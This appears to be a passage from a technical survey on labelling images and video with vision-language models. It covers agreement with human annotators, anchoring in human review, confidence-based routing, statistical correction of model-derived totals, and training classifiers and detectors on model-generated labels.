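In *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?*, Mushkani (2025) had 12 people from seven community groups describe 100 Montreal street scenes, half of them photographs and half computer-generated. The people and seven models filled in the same form, which covered 30 aspects, from seating to overall impression. For aspects that allowed several labels, Mushkani measured overlap as the number of labels chosen by both the model and the people, divided by the number chosen by either. Claude Sonnet did best, with an overlap of 0.48 on those aspects and a score of 0.31 across the whole form.

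Models did better on visible properties than on impressions, and better on aspects where people agreed more. A low score on an aspect where people disagree is therefore weak evidence that a model has misread the picture. The human consensus also came from only one to three annotators per scene.

*Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, a June 2026 paper on the same data, reports that several models chose "Not applicable" for overall impression more often than people did. This is probably partly because the prompt told models to answer "Not applicable" whenever the evidence was unclear, while people distinguished between that and "Cannot judge". Counting "Not applicable" as an ordinary label when scoring models can inflate agreement, but dropping it hides how often a model declined to answer.

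Some of the disagreement comes from the form. People must choose one overall impression from a list that includes "inviting", "comfortable" and "safe and secure". A square can be all three, so two people who feel the same about it can tick different boxes.

### Emotions in faces

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Facial Emotion Annotation with Large Language Models* (Zhang and Fu, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini on 2,339 clips of one or two seconds from FERV39k, a collection of face videos. With the best method, which joined five frames into one picture, the model matched the existing labels on 46% of clips when choosing among seven emotions, and on 65% when choosing among only "negative", "neutral" and "positive". Because 56% of the clips are labelled negative, a program that always answered "negative" would score about 9 points below the model on the three-way task. Zhang and Fu instead compare the model's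 65% with the 33% expected from random guessing.

When the model chose among seven emotions, 79% of its "happy" labels were correct, but only 39% of its "sad" labels were. The published precision and recall imply that it labelled about 900 clips "sad", while the dataset has 501 sad clips. It identified only 28% of the "neutral" clips.

A second person might also have chosen some of those extra "sad" labels. FERV39k has only one label per clip, so the results can't separate the model's errors from reasonable disagreement. In Zhang and Fu's comparison, the best classifier trained on the dataset reached only 47%. This also suggests that the labels are hard to predict from the faces, though these classifiers are fairly old designs.

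### Coding images for social science

Social scientists often need labels that mix what a picture shows with what it means. GPT-4o classified the Instagram images with three worked examples of each type in its prompt. It reached an F1 of 0.90 for campaign events and 0.89 for collages, which together make up about two thirds of the images, but only 0.51 for "behind the scenes". Human annotators also agreed less on the question that defines "behind the scenes" than on the other eight questions, with an alpha of 0.66. Achmann-Denkler and colleagues removed the images that their annotators couldn't classify, so the model would probably do worse on the complete collection.

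The decision tree that helped people barely improved the model's accuracy, which was 82% with the whole tree in one prompt and 81% with plain descriptions of the types. Asking the tree's questions one at a time lowered accuracy to 77%, probably because an early mistake sends an image down the wrong branch.

Prasse, Jung and colleagues (*From Codebooks to VLMs*, 2026) used vision-language models to label images from posts about climate change on X. Their best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, had an average accuracy across categories of 76% for animals, 70% for climate action, 67% for both consequences of climate change and type of image, and 61% for setting. They argue that a model with moderate accuracy on single images can still recover overall trends, and that a researcher counting polar bears, for example, needs an accurate total more than a correct label on every image.

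To test this, they calculated the total variation distance between the model's category totals and the reference totals. This distance is the smallest share of images that would have to change category to make the totals equal.

| | 50,000 images, labels made by models and checked by people | 1,038 popular images, labelled by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Type of image | 0.09 | 0.05 |
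| Climate action | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Setting | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Consequences | 0.46 | 0.39 |

The argument holds for animals and image types but fails for consequences on both sets, because the model applied these labels too often. In the larger set, it correctly classified only 31% of the images that showed no consequence of climate change, and gave most of the rest a label such as "floods" or "drought". Whether a picture of a flooded street shows a consequence of climate change is partly a matter of interpretation, but a researcher who used these labels would greatly overestimate how often people post pictures of such consequences.

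The larger set is also a weaker test than its size suggests. An earlier Gemini model described the images, a language model turned the descriptions into labels, and people then confirmed the labels. This may favour Gemini, and people who see a suggested label may disagree with each other less than people who see none.

Even a perfect match in the totals means only that the errors cancelled out in that collection. They may not cancel out in next year's posts if the mix of images changes.

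Hidden meanings are even harder to label. Nemani and Garimella (2026), in *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, studied WhatsApp messages that people in about 100 places in India donated during the 2024 general election. Models did well on broad labels such as "political" and "news", but were much less reliable on misinformation, hate speech and hostility expressed through allusions to caste. Nemani and Garimella attribute the failures to the rarity of such messages, implied meanings and cultural context. An annotator from elsewhere, whether a person or a model, may miss a caste slur in a meme that is obvious to its target.

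### One consistent viewpoint

Variation between human annotators is sometimes a reason to use a model. If one annotator labels the photographs from one city and a stricter annotator labels those from another, the difference between the annotators will look like a difference between the cities. A model with a fixed prompt and version applies much the same standard to both. For comparisons, a constant standard can matter more than a correct one, just as a bathroom scale that reads a kilogram too high still shows whether someone has gained weight.

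Labelling all the photographs with one model allows a fair comparison only if the model's bias is the same for everything being compared. A model that rates streets as more threatening because they are narrow will consistently underrate the safety of old town centres. Assigning the photographs to annotators at random, or having several people label each one, can also keep annotators' standards from distorting a comparison.

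The June 2026 paper on street scenes raises the more basic objection that a model judging comfort or safety applies one fixed interpretation of those words, so its labels hide the variety of human views. Residents who see their street differently then have less evidence to cite if they want to challenge the result.

Consistent labels can also differ widely from people's. In Lyu and colleagues' comparison of image pairs, described earlier, the models agreed with one another more than the people did, but the two groups' majority answers agreed with a kappa of only 0.15.

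The effect of replacing human annotators with a model depends on whether their disagreement is noise or a difference in viewpoint. One way to find out is to ask the same people again after a few weeks. If their answers change at random, little is lost by using a model, but if each person repeats the same answer and they still differ from one another, the model replaces several viewpoints with one.

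The best evidence on whose viewpoint a label reflects comes from art. In *ArtECulture*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2026) collected the emotions that native speakers of English, Chinese and Arabic felt on seeing 6,792 artworks, and kept only works for which each group had a majority emotion. The majority emotion was the same in all three groups for just 13.6% of the works and different in each group for 20.3%. Some of the difference may come from how the names of emotions translate.

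Chen and colleagues then told 16 models which culture's response to predict. Every model was most accurate for English speakers, and nearly all were least accurate for Arabic speakers.

| Accuracy | English | Chinese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.2% | 50.8% | 39.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.2% | 51.3% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.6% | 41.8% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.3% | 45.4% | 41.5% |
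| Qwen3.5-27B, trained on the labels | 66.1% | 76.6% | 61.7% |

After training, Qwen was most accurate for Chinese speakers (last row), so their answers weren't inherently harder to predict. The untrained models apparently lacked the information needed to predict them. Giving GPT-5.5 notes on the emotions that each culture associates with things in the picture, such as a full moon, raised its accuracy for Chinese speakers from 41.8% to 61.5% but added only about 2 points for English speakers. The Arabic labels remained the hardest to predict even after training, so the lower accuracy on them probably comes partly from the labels themselves.

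Language is only a rough proxy for culture. For example, about three quarters of the Arabic speakers Chen and colleagues recruited for the newly added artworks lived in Egypt. Annotators' background also matters less for some tasks. Santavirta and colleagues cite an earlier study of the same film clips that found no evidence that the viewer's sex, age or ethnicity had a major effect on the ratings. A user who doesn't know whether background matters for their task can have people from the relevant groups label a few hundred images and check whether the model matches one group better than another.

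## Human review and statistical correction of model labels

People can improve labels that a model has produced, but each check reduces the savings. Users divide the work in three ways. In pre-annotation, a person sees the model's label for every item and may accept, change or reject it. In confidence-based routing, people check only the items the model seems unsure about. In sampling, people label a random selection from scratch, and the user compares their labels with the model's to correct the totals for the whole collection.

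Unlike pre-annotation and routing, sampling does not change individual labels, so it suits a researcher who wants to know how common bicycles are, but not a platform that has to decide about one person's video.

### Editing every label

Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, ran a controlled comparison of labelling with and without AI suggestions on ambiguous, surveillance-style footage. Eighteen volunteers each labelled ten clips, marking where events began and ended, naming them, and classifying them as normal or abnormal. For five clips they started from the suggestions of a CLIP-based system trained on video, and they labelled the other five without suggestions. Nobody saw the same clip twice, and six people annotated each of the 30 clips.

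The suggestions cut the average time per clip by 23% (confidence interval 12% to 33%), from 190 to 146 seconds. They also made people's labels more alike. Agreement between pairs of annotators rose from 0.62 to 0.67 on a chance-corrected measure of how similarly they divided up a clip. When annotators marked the same event, the standard deviation of their end times fell from 2.1 to 1.2 seconds.

The rise in agreement probably came partly from people marking the same events or giving them the same names. Gutiérrez and colleagues think the suggestions mainly made the timing more consistent, because the variety of labels barely changed (its entropy was 1.17 with suggestions and 1.18 without). But they calculated the entropy from the share of each clip that had each label, pooled over annotators, and those shares are the same whether two people mark a fight in the same half of a clip or in different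 halves. They also measured agreement in blocks of 25 seconds, which a shift of a second or two seldom affects.

The editing logs are consistent with the labels having become more accurate or just more uniform. Annotators left only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged, moved the boundaries of 65% and relabelled 50%, but deleted none. Someone who starts from a list of suggested events may adjust each one without asking whether it belongs there. The study had no independent correct answers to check the labels against, so it can't show which happened.

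### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency to rely too heavily on an initial suggestion. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research on checking survey codes for four reasons why people accept wrong suggestions: they save effort, use rules of thumb, trust sources they like, and assume that suggestions follow some logic.

Of the reasons a reviewer might accept a suggested label, only trust in its source clearly depends on knowing where the label came from. Hiding the source, as the ImageNet relabellers did in their blind second look, therefore leaves most of these reasons in place. For example, accepting "bicycle" is still quicker than working out what else the object might be.

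Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 crowd workers to check suggested emissions figures against tables in company reports. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, including the errors, and presented them as coming from an AI. People caught 82% of the misspelt figures and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke a written rule about which values count. This is a bad sign for image labelling, where many systematic errors break similar rules. If the guidelines exclude cyclists in advertisements, a reviewer who has forgotten the rule will see a cyclist tagged "bicycle" and accept the tag.

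Participants who had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion rejected fewer suggestions than the others. They so missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%). A bonus for the most accurate workers made no meaningful difference. People with a negative view of AI caught more errors than those who liked it.

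Everyone in this experiment saw suggestions, so it measures how well people catch errors, not how many errors the suggestions cause. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) comes closer to measuring the second. It reports anchoring among crowd workers on a deliberately ambiguous text task.

Anchoring also makes agreement between annotators a less reliable check on quality, because people who edit the same suggestion may all keep the same mistake. A human ceiling measured from these edits is too high, and a model that resembles the one that made the suggestions will look better than it is.

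One way to limit anchoring is to have people record what they see before they see the model's answer. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, do this for long video descriptions:

1. A trained annotator labels details that are easy to miss, such as camera shake and changes of focus.
2. A model drafts a description from those labels.
3. The annotator writes a critique of the draft, saying what is wrong or missing.
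4. The model revises the draft, and the annotator adjusts the critique until the description is right.

In their user study, this was faster and more accurate than editing descriptions by hand. For simple tags, however, having people answer before they see the model's answer takes about as long as labelling from scratch, so it would remove most of the time saved.

### Checking only the doubtful labels

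With confidence-based routing, a program keeps every label whose confidence is above a threshold and sends the rest to people. The confidence can be a number the model writes when asked how sure it is, or a value computed from the probabilities it gave to the tokens in its answer.

Routing works only if wrong labels tend to have lower confidence than right ones. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, checking the least confident fifth of the labels finds about a fifth of the errors, no better than checking a random fifth. Researchers measure how well confidence separates right labels from wrong ones with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right label has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if every right label has higher confidence than every wrong one.

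In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) compared the two signals on 100 food photographs, each with four possible answers. He degraded the photographs in six ways at three strengths. The table gives results for Qwen2-VL-2B, a small, older model, in conditions where it made at least seven errors.

| | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
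|---|---|---|---|
| Strong glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strong motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Very low resolution | 92% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate low light | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe low light | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Qwen's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, even in severe low light, where it did no better than guessing. Its token probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better until the light became very poor. Most of these scores depend on only 7 to 13 errors, so they are rough. The other model, SmolVLM, seldom stated a usable confidence, and its token probabilities were less informative than Qwen's.

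Evidence on larger models is mixed. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the reasoning that Qwen3-VL-8B had written before its answer. The model's stated confidence in what it had seen barely changed in about two thirds of cases or more. Training the model to state better-calibrated confidence made this slightly more common. Its stated confidence therefore seems to depend little on the evidence it describes.

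*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested current commercial models on general questions and found that larger models and higher reasoning settings usually gave more realistic confidence. It scored models by the average squared difference between confidence and correctness, where 0 is perfect and answering "50%" every time scores 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, the worst result, although it was the most accurate model in the climate-change image study described earlier. A cheap model can therefore label images accurately even if its stated confidence is a poor basis for routing.

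A confidence threshold that works for one task may also fail on another. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) kept only the labels that a model gave with a confidence of at least 0.9. At least 85% of those labels were right on just 6 of 14 text tasks. Their accuracy was 97.5% for figurative language but 61% for predicting whether a conversation would turn toxic.

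Researchers can check whether several models agree instead of relying on one model's confidence. For *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, researchers ran two models twice each and sent every case without a unanimous answer to experts. They treated even the unanimous answers as provisional. *TRAE* (2026), a system for labelling company documents, combines agreement with confidence, and its confidence scores were more reliable when the system counted them only where all its models agreed. Neither approach catches errors that the models share, which are common on images.

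At TikTok, Chen and colleagues divide videos between two automatic labellers. The system keeps a trained classifier's label when the score is close to 0 or 1. Otherwise, a slower agent that can look up past decisions and zoom in on frames relabels the video. On sexually suggestive videos, the combination had an F1 of 81.3, compared with 62.2 for the classifier alone and 76.5 for the agent alone. The company reports that sharing the work between people and models in production reduced human labour by 27% for sexually suggestive videos, 52% for clickbait and 85% for misleading promotions, with no loss of quality.

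The saving in money is smaller. For sexually suggestive videos, Chen and colleagues put it at 13 to 18% with commercial models and 25% with TikTok's own model. Those figures match a calculation that includes the model's cost only for the videos it takes over from people. But if the model has to process every video to find the doubtful ones, the commercial models would cost more than they save, since they would add 34 to 51% of the human budget and save 27% of it. TikTok's model would still save about 20%.

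Whatever signal is used to choose labels for human review, reviewers don't see the mistakes a model makes with high confidence. If a model labels mopeds as bicycles with high confidence, all of those labels stay in place. To find out how often this happens, people have to check a random sample of the labels that were not sent for review.

### Correcting a total

A researcher who needs only a total can leave the wrong labels in place and correct the count. The number of correct "bicycle" tags equals the number of tags times precision. It also equals the number of photographs that really contain a bicycle times recall. Setting the two equal and dividing by the size of the collection gives

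true share = called share × precision / recall

where the called share is the share of photographs that the model tags. In the example of 100 street photographs, the model tagged 25% with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75, so the true share is 25% × 0.60 / 0.75 = 20%.

Guo's two model judges marked 7.5% of the labels as wrong in a random set of ImageNet images. Multiplying that rate by their precision (0.68) and dividing by their recall (0.47) gives a corrected estimate of 10.9%, close to the 11.0% found by the human relabelling.

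This match was guaranteed because the precision and recall came from the same images. The published rates imply that the judges flagged 22 labels, 15 of which were wrong, and that 32 labels were wrong in total. The formula multiplies 22 by the precision (15/22) and divides by the recall (15/32), which gives 32. The remaining tenth of a point is rounding. The formula is useful when a researcher measures the error rates on a checked sample and applies them to unchecked images, but it then depends on the model making the same errors on both.

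### When error rates come from other data

Precision is a poor figure to carry over to a new collection, because it falls when the thing being labelled is rarer. Recall and the false-positive rate, f, which is the share of negative items that the model wrongly flags, don't depend directly on how common the thing is. In terms of these,

called share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × f

and therefore

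true share = (called share − f) / (recall − f)

Guo's judges called 4.0% of the labels wrong in a sample of 600 images from ImageNet-A. On the random ImageNet images, the judges had a recall of 0.47 and a false-positive rate of about 2.7%. Correcting the 4.0% for these rates gives an estimate of about 3% wrong labels. On the three harder sets of ImageNet images, their false-positive rate was above 4%, so the same correction gives a negative number, which can only be read as zero. Guo's published estimate is therefore 0 to 3%.

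Guo's volunteer annotator found that 10% of the labels in ImageNet-A were wrong, with a confidence interval from 5% to 16%. The statistical correction failed because the judges had found about half of the wrong labels on random ImageNet images but only 1 of 14 in ImageNet-A. Using the precision and recall from the random images instead would give an estimate of 5.8%, still well below 10%.

The choice of which dataset to borrow error rates from can also matter more than the correction itself. For the parts of ImageNet-Hard that don't come from ImageNet, the judges called 30.5% of labels wrong, while the annotator found 41% wrong. The corrected figure ranged from 32% to 72%, depending on which of the four ImageNet sets supplied the error rates.

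The same thing can happen within one project. In the earlier example of two cities with the same number of bicycles, the model tags 17.2% of the photographs from the first and 14.0% from the second, because its recall is 0.86 in one and 0.70 in the other. Dividing each city's figure by its own recall gives the true 20% for both. Dividing both by the average recall of 0.78 gives 22.1% and 17.9%, which slightly widens the false difference.

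### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method introduced in 2023, avoids borrowed error rates. People label a random sample from the collection itself, and the model labels both the sample and the rest. For a yes/no label, the estimate is

estimate = H + λ(F − M)

where H is the share of "yes" labels that people give in the sample, M is the share that the model gives in the same sample, and F is the share that the model gives in the rest of the collection. The weight λ sets how far the estimate relies on the model. With λ = 0 the model has no effect. With λ = 1 the estimate is F + (H − M), which is the model's share plus the average correction that people made in the sample.

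Suppose a model labels 10,000 street photographs and tags 25.0% of them "bicycle". People and the model both label a further 400, chosen at random from the same collection. People find bicycles in 84 of these (21.0%), while the model tags 106 (26.5%). The model tagged a larger share of the sample than of the other photographs, which suggests that the sample happened to contain a slightly higher share of bicycle photographs than the collection. With λ = 1, the estimate is 21.0 − 1 × (26.5 − 25.0) = 19.5%. With λ = 0.51, the best value for a model with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.75, the estimate is 21.0 − 0.51 × (26.5 − 25.0) = 20.2%.

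The 95% margin is about ±3.9 points when the researcher ignores the model. Giving a mediocre model's labels full weight (λ = 1) leaves the margin at about ±3.9 points, but giving them about half weight (λ = 0.51) narrows it to about ±3.2.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the model is badly biased. A poor model only makes the estimate less precise, and with a well-chosen λ it is still at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone. Premise 4 therefore doesn't have to be true for totals. If the model misses every half-hidden bicycle, the human labels correct the total, because the sample contains such bicycles in the right proportion and people count them.

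This depends on several conditions:

- The sample must be random. Labels that people checked because the model was unsure don't qualify, since they overstate its error rate.
- The same model, prompt and preparation of the images must apply to the sample and the rest. If the provider replaces the model halfway through, each half needs its own sample.
- The researcher must not tune the prompt on the sample, or the model will look more accurate there than elsewhere.
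- The people must label without seeing the model's answer. Anchoring would pull H towards M and hide part of the error.
- Their labels must be right, or at least be what the researcher wants to measure. The method corrects the model towards the annotators, including their mistakes.
- The items must be independent. Ten frames from one clip tell the researcher much less than ten frames from ten clips.

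*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that when the collection is much larger than the sample, the method reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of about ρ², the squared correlation between the model's labels and people's. For the model above, ρ² is 1/3, so the method saves about a third of the human labels.

They also tried the method on images, using 33,126 photographs of skin lesions, of which 1.8% showed melanoma. The task was to detect a change of one percentage point in that share. This would require 1,334 confirmed diagnoses without a model and 1,296 with a classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors, only 3% fewer. The classifier ranked the images reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.83 for melanoma, but ρ² was below 0.05 because the disease was so rare.

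The saving is smaller when the object is rare, even if the model is accurate. For the earlier example model, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, ρ² is 0.83 if 20% of the photographs contain the object, but 0.28 if 0.5% do.

### How many items to check

For a 95% margin of ±m around a share p, a researcher needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) × (1 − ρ²) / m²

human labels, provided that the collection is much larger than n. Without a model, ρ² is 0. The table gives the numbers for an object that appears in 20% of photographs.

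| Margin | People only | With the weaker model (ρ² = 0.33) | With the more accurate model (ρ² = 0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 246 | 164 | 42 |
| ±3 points | 683 | 456 | 116 |
| ±2 points | 1,537 | 1,025 | 261 |
| ±1 point | 6,147 | 4,098 | 1,044 |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many labels. Comparing two cities requires a separate sample from each, and the margin on the difference is about 1.4 times the margin on each city's share. In simulations, Chen and colleagues' formulas became unreliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 human labels. Rare objects require more labels than that because a small sample may not contain any.

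Measuring recall takes more work than estimating a total, because only photographs that contain the object can be used. To measure a recall of about 0.75 for bicycles to within 10 points, people need about 72 photographs that contain bicycles. If a fifth of the collection does, a random sample of 360 should include about that many. If one photograph in 200 does, people would have to look through about 14,400. Even for ImageNet, Guo's random set of 292 images contained only 32 wrong labels, so the judges' true recall, measured at 0.47, could plausibly be anywhere from 0.31 to 0.64.

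## Model labels as training data

A classifier trained on a model's labels learns from the wrong labels too, whereas people can correct a total computed from those labels afterwards. Someone with 100,000 street photographs might have a vision-language model tag them, then train a small, fast classifier on the tags. This classifier is often nearly as good as one trained on human labels, even if a quarter of the tags are wrong. The distribution of the errors can matter more than their number.

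### Why scattered errors partly cancel

Suppose there are 10,000 photographs of single vehicles, 2,000 each of cars, buses, trucks, bicycles and motorbikes. One labeller mislabels a random 20% of each category and spreads the errors evenly over the other four names. Another labels every bus a truck and makes no other mistakes, so 20% of its labels are also wrong.

| Labels on the 2,000 bus photographs | Random errors | Buses called trucks |
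|---|---|---|
| "Bus" | 1,600 | 0 |
| "Truck" | 100 | 2,000 |
| Any other name | 300 | 0 |
| Best accuracy a classifier can learn, over all vehicles | 100% | 80% |

A classifier learns which label usually goes with a given appearance. If the labelling errors are random, images of buses still usually have the label "bus", so the classifier can be more accurate than its own training labels. If the labels consistently call buses trucks, the classifier learns to do the same, and adding more photographs labelled this way only reinforces the mistake.

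The same reasoning applies to yes/no tags. Let p be the chance that a photograph with a certain appearance contains a bus. If the labeller's recall and its false-positive rate, f, are the same for every kind of photograph, the chance that it tags the photograph "bus" is

q = p × recall + (1 − p) × f = f + (recall − f) × p

A classifier trained on enough of these tags learns the probability that the model tags an object instead of the probability that the object is present. As long as the model's recall is higher than its false-positive rate, the first probability rises with the second, so the classifier still ranks the photographs in the right order. Mean average precision depends only on that order, so scattered errors needn't lower it, although they can change the best cut-off for a "yes". The order changes if the false-positive rate is higher for some photographs, such as street scenes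 where the model tends to report buses that aren't there.

In practice, random errors reduce accuracy because training sets are limited. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured this effect on a text classifier that sorts messages into categories such as support topics. Trained on 2,818 messages, the classifier was right 86.9% of the time. Changing 10% of the labels at random made no detectable difference, and changing 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. When they changed 20% of the labels to the option most easily confused with the right one, accuracy fell 7.4 points to about 79.5%, no better than the 79.8% the classifier reached with 564 messages and unaltered labels.

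Khan and Misri trained only once on each altered label set, and the original labels came from a model. They also used the test messages to identify which options were easily confused, which may exaggerate the larger loss. The difference is still in the direction expected from the bus example.

Real model labels contain both kinds of error. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) compared a language model's labels with randomly altered ones on a text dataset where about half the labels in each set were wrong. Accuracy varied more across categories for the language model's labels. Errors in image labels are also uneven, and are more common for rare categories and hidden objects.

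### Classifiers trained on image tags

Xie and colleagues trained a ResNet-101 classifier on each of several sets of labels for the same images. The table shows each classifier's mean average precision against the datasets' human labels. Qwen3-VL-8B produced the yes/no, full-list and TagLLM labels.

| Source of the training labels | COCO | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 83.3 | about 48.5 |
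| TagLLM (a list, then yes/no checks) | 82.7 | 46.5 |
| Yes/no questions | 80.8 | 43.5 |
| Full list | 78.8 | 43.3 |
| RAM++, a specialised tagging model | 79.1 | 39.4 |
| CLIP | 66.9 | 27.8 |

On COCO, about a quarter of the yes/no tags differ from the human labels, but the classifier trained on these tags scored only 2.5 points lower than the one trained on human labels. The gap was 0.6 points with TagLLM.

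The gaps are larger on Objects365. Xie and colleagues report that TagLLM narrowed the gap from 3.7 points to 1.4, but those figures are for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table's score of about 48.5 for training on human labels is inferred from them. Training on the smaller model's labels falls about 5 points below that score with yes/no questions and 2 points below it with TagLLM. The classifier trained on the smaller model's yes/no tags still reached about 90% of the human-trained score, even though more than half of those tags are wrong by the human labels.

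On COCO, classifiers trained on the full list of tags scored about the same as those trained on RAM++'s tags, even though the full list includes many false tags. The full list misses few real tags, while RAM++ is rarely wrong but finds only 55% of the human tags. On Objects365, where RAM++ misses even more, classifiers trained on the full list scored 4 points higher.

For many Objects365 categories, the classifier trained on model labels beat the one trained on human labels. Xie and colleagues attribute this to human mistakes on objects that are hard to recognise. That is plausible, but with 251 categories, the first classifier would do better on some by chance.

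### What human test labels can't show

The test labels in these experiments came from the same annotation process as the human training labels, so a classifier trained on human labels can score higher by copying the annotators' habits, as EVA-02 did on ImageNet. If annotators usually left parked bicycles untagged, a classifier that learned to ignore them would score better than one that found them. The experiments could therefore overstate how good human labels are for training.

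The test also misses mistakes that people and the model share, because classifiers trained on either set of labels will probably repeat them and the test will count them as correct.

The gap of 0.6 points on COCO therefore measures how well model labels substitute for COCO's own labels, not how accurate either classifier is. Corrected test labels could change the comparison. On ImageNet, Kisel and colleagues found that corrections raised generative models' own scores by up to 10.8%, but nobody has repeated the Objects365 training comparison with corrected labels.

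### Objects the labeller leaves out

A detector has to name each object and draw a box around it. Griffin and colleagues trained detectors from scratch on the same images, using either human boxes or boxes from small models prompted with category names. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, counting a box as correct if its overlap (IoU) with the human box was above 0.5.

The smallest detector scored 0.756 on VOC, a collection with 20 common categories, when trained on human labels and 0.715 when trained on model labels. On COCO the scores were 0.496 and 0.460. A larger detector trained on model labels did better than the smallest one trained on human labels, scoring 0.768 on VOC and 0.538 on COCO. Someone who can run the larger detector may therefore be better off saving on labelling by using model labels, although human labels raised the larger detector's scores further, to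 0.817 and 0.588.

The confidence threshold for keeping a box mattered as well. These are the results on VOC for one labelling model, YOLO-World:

| Threshold | Precision of the labels | Recall of the labels | Score of the trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.715 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.681 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.612 |

The labels with the fewest false boxes produced the worst detector. During training, any part of an image without a box counts as background, so each missed bus becomes an example of a bus to ignore. But too many false boxes also make a detector worse. Another labelling model, Grounding DINO, drew almost 148,000 boxes on VOC at the lowest of these thresholds, nearly four times as many as people had, and the detector trained on them did worse than the one trained on its labels from the middle threshold.

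Model labels did much worse on driving footage, where human labels scored 0.434 and the best model labels scored 0.298. Griffin and colleagues suggest that the labelling models were trained on few images from a driver's viewpoint.

Errors in model labels carry over to detectors trained on them, most clearly in the category "rider", meaning a person on a bicycle or motorbike. Some labelling models never used this label at any threshold. Detectors trained on labels from two of the three models scored 0.000 on riders, and the best of the others reached 0.044, compared with 0.313 with human labels. The name "rider" may have been too ambiguous, and a fuller description in the prompt might have helped. The average over ten categories shows little of the problem, because losing riders completely lowers it by only 0.03.

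### Captions that replace web text

Developers also train models on captions, many of which are now written by other models. The usual alternative for web images is the text a site attached to them, which may barely describe them. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that vision-language models performed significantly better when trained on its model-written captions than on the original web text. This may be partly because model-written captions mention more. Those in *Synthetic Captions for Open-Vocabulary Zero-Shot Segmentation* (2025) included about 20 times as many of the relevant concepts as the raw captions.

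Some tasks have almost no human-written text to train on. *VoCap* (2025), a model that describes individual objects in video, had only automatic captions as direct training data for that task, and its performance collapsed without them. *CaptionFormer* (2025) describes a similar model that was both trained and tested on automatic captions, so the measured gain from training on them could have been partly an artefact. Its developers also wrote captions by hand for 476 objects in 100 videos and found a comparable gain when testing on those.

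These results show that model captions are better than poor captions or none, but not that they match careful human ones. Even ordinary users' captions can be better for some purposes. In *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), which used Facebook and Instagram videos, replacing users' captions with model-written ones improved video search but lowered classification accuracy. The researchers suspected that repetitive phrasing caused the drop, so they had a language model rewrite the captions.

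*VisPlay* (2025) compares training on image questions that a model generated for itself with training on a human-curated set. Average accuracy was similar, but the developers say the comparison wasn't a strict ablation (a test that changes one thing at a time).

### Detailed video captions

Training data made by models helps less when the task depends on fine detail. In *PerceptionLM*, Cho, Madotto and colleagues (2025) generated 66 million captions and questions with open models and measured how errors fell as training compute increased. The error rate followed a power of compute, with an exponent of −0.15 on general questions about videos and −0.03 on harder questions, such as those about the details and timing of actions. Ten times the compute would therefore remove about 29% of the errors on general questions but only 7% on the harder ones. In response, the team collected 2.8 million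 human-labelled examples of detailed questions and captions.

Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molmo2*, also returned to human annotators for video captions, mainly because they wanted a model that didn't depend on closed models. Annotators described the videos aloud, and language models tidied the transcripts and added details from individual frames. The captions average 924 words, compared with 547 in LLaVA-Video, a collection of model-written captions. Longer captions aren't necessarily better, and some of the extra words came from models.

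Cen and colleagues made the most direct comparison. Their expert annotators critique a model's draft caption until it is right. They scored each trained model by how many short word sequences its captions shared with reference captions. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 12.0 after training on the finished captions alone. Adding the experts' critiques, and their preferences between drafts and finished captions, raised the score to 18.2. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the critiques instead, the score was 12.7.

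The reference captions came from the same expert process, which favours the experts' critiques. But when Cen and colleagues had Gemini insert mistakes into those critiques, the score fell to 12.1, so the critiques' accuracy clearly mattered. The researchers then had their trained Qwen model caption about 150,000 professional videos and trained a video generator on those captions. It followed prompts better than one trained on captions from the off-the-shelf Qwen model. A limited amount of expert work can therefore improve a much larger set of captions written by a model.

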